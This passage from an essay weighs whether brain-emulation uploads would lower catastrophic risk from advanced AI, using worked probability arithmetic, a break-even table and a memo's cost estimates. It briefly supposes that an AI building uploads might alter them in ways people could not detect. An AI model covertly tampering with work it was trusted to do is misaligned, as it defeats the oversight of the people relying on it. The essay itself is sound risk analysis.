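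The essay has a good reply to the commenter. Uploads can rescue people from dangerous AI only if human brains have some important ability that AI still lacks. A project that put this ability into a computer would also bring it within reach of AI companies. If a ban stopped ordinary AI research, brain research would become one of the main remaining sources of new algorithms. Partial emulations are therefore least dangerous while AI companies advance freely and most dangerous during a ban, which is also when uploads would have the best chance of arriving first.

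### Two transitions instead of one

As Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence*, even a successful brain-emulation project would not remove the danger from autonomous AI, because someone could still build such an AI later. If uploads come first, humanity has to survive two transitions, one to uploads and another to superintelligent AI. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help people introduce uploads safely, so there may be only one dangerous transition.

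Suppose that the arrival of AI has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if people face it without uploads, and that the arrival of uploads has a 10 per cent chance. If uploads make no difference to the later danger from AI, the total risk is

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37 per cent

which is worse than the 30 per cent without them. If their work on alignment halves the later danger to 15 per cent, the total is

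1 − (0.9 × 0.85) = 23.5 per cent

The two orders are equally dangerous if uploads cut the risk from AI by just over a quarter, to about 22 per cent, because that offsets the risk uploads bring themselves.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be without uploads. For someone who puts that risk at 8 per cent, uploads that carry a 10 per cent risk make things worse even if they make AI perfectly safe. This helps to explain why uploading appeals to people as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that developing uploads early might reduce the risk from uploads themselves, but one commenter on the essay warns that enhanced uploads would concentrate power even if nobody built an autonomous AI. Uploads might also increase the later danger from AI if rival groups of them raced to build it, since they could finish sooner than people would have.

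These figures compare a world that has uploads with one that does not. A project to create uploads might not finish before AI arrives. If it does, the total risk in the favourable example falls by 6.5 percentage points, from 30 to 23.5 per cent. If AI arrives first, the project's partial results may have made AI more dangerous by leaving less time for safety work. The table shows how much risk a failed project could add before the attempt did more harm than good on average.

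| Chance that uploads come first | Largest acceptable increase in AI risk if they don't |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.07 percentage points |
| 5 per cent | 0.34 percentage points |
| 20 per cent | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50 per cent | 6.5 percentage points |

Whether uploads would make the world safer therefore depends mainly on how much they would reduce the later risk from AI. The case for trying to create them depends just as much on the chance of succeeding before advanced AI arrives. That chance looks very small unless AI development stops for a long time, since Schons forecasts that a human emulation is at least two decades away. Bostrom also worried that a push for uploading would produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. He thought this kind of AI might be especially unsafe.

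### If AI develops uploading

Advanced AI may well come first and then help to develop uploading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this order as likely. Tracing the neurons in brain images used to be the most expensive part of mapping, and AI could do it almost without human help, but the physical work would still take at least six months and probably more than a year. Even a year-long scan would need about 16,000 microscopes.

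Meanwhile, the AI that planned the work would keep improving, so the first uploads would probably arrive after people had made the most important decisions about that AI. People would also have to trust it to copy the brain faithfully, because it might change the upload in ways they could not detect. If they had good reason to trust it with that, they would already have solved much of the problem they wanted uploads to solve.

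Uploads could still affect the outcome if governments halted AI development at that point and waited for them. The memo gives about a 1 per cent chance that uploads would be useful and such a halt politically possible. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would bring uploads forward by about 0.3 months. This would matter only if the halt collapsed in that interval, which has a probability of roughly 0.3 per cent. Even if having uploads in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the expected reduction in risk from the spending is only about three in a million.

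That is small even compared with the single day by which the same money would bring AI forward. If an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.11 percentage points, losing one day of preparation does more harm than the earlier uploads do good. All these numbers are rough guesses, but they show that the speed of AI makes both the benefits and the dangers of emulation research small.
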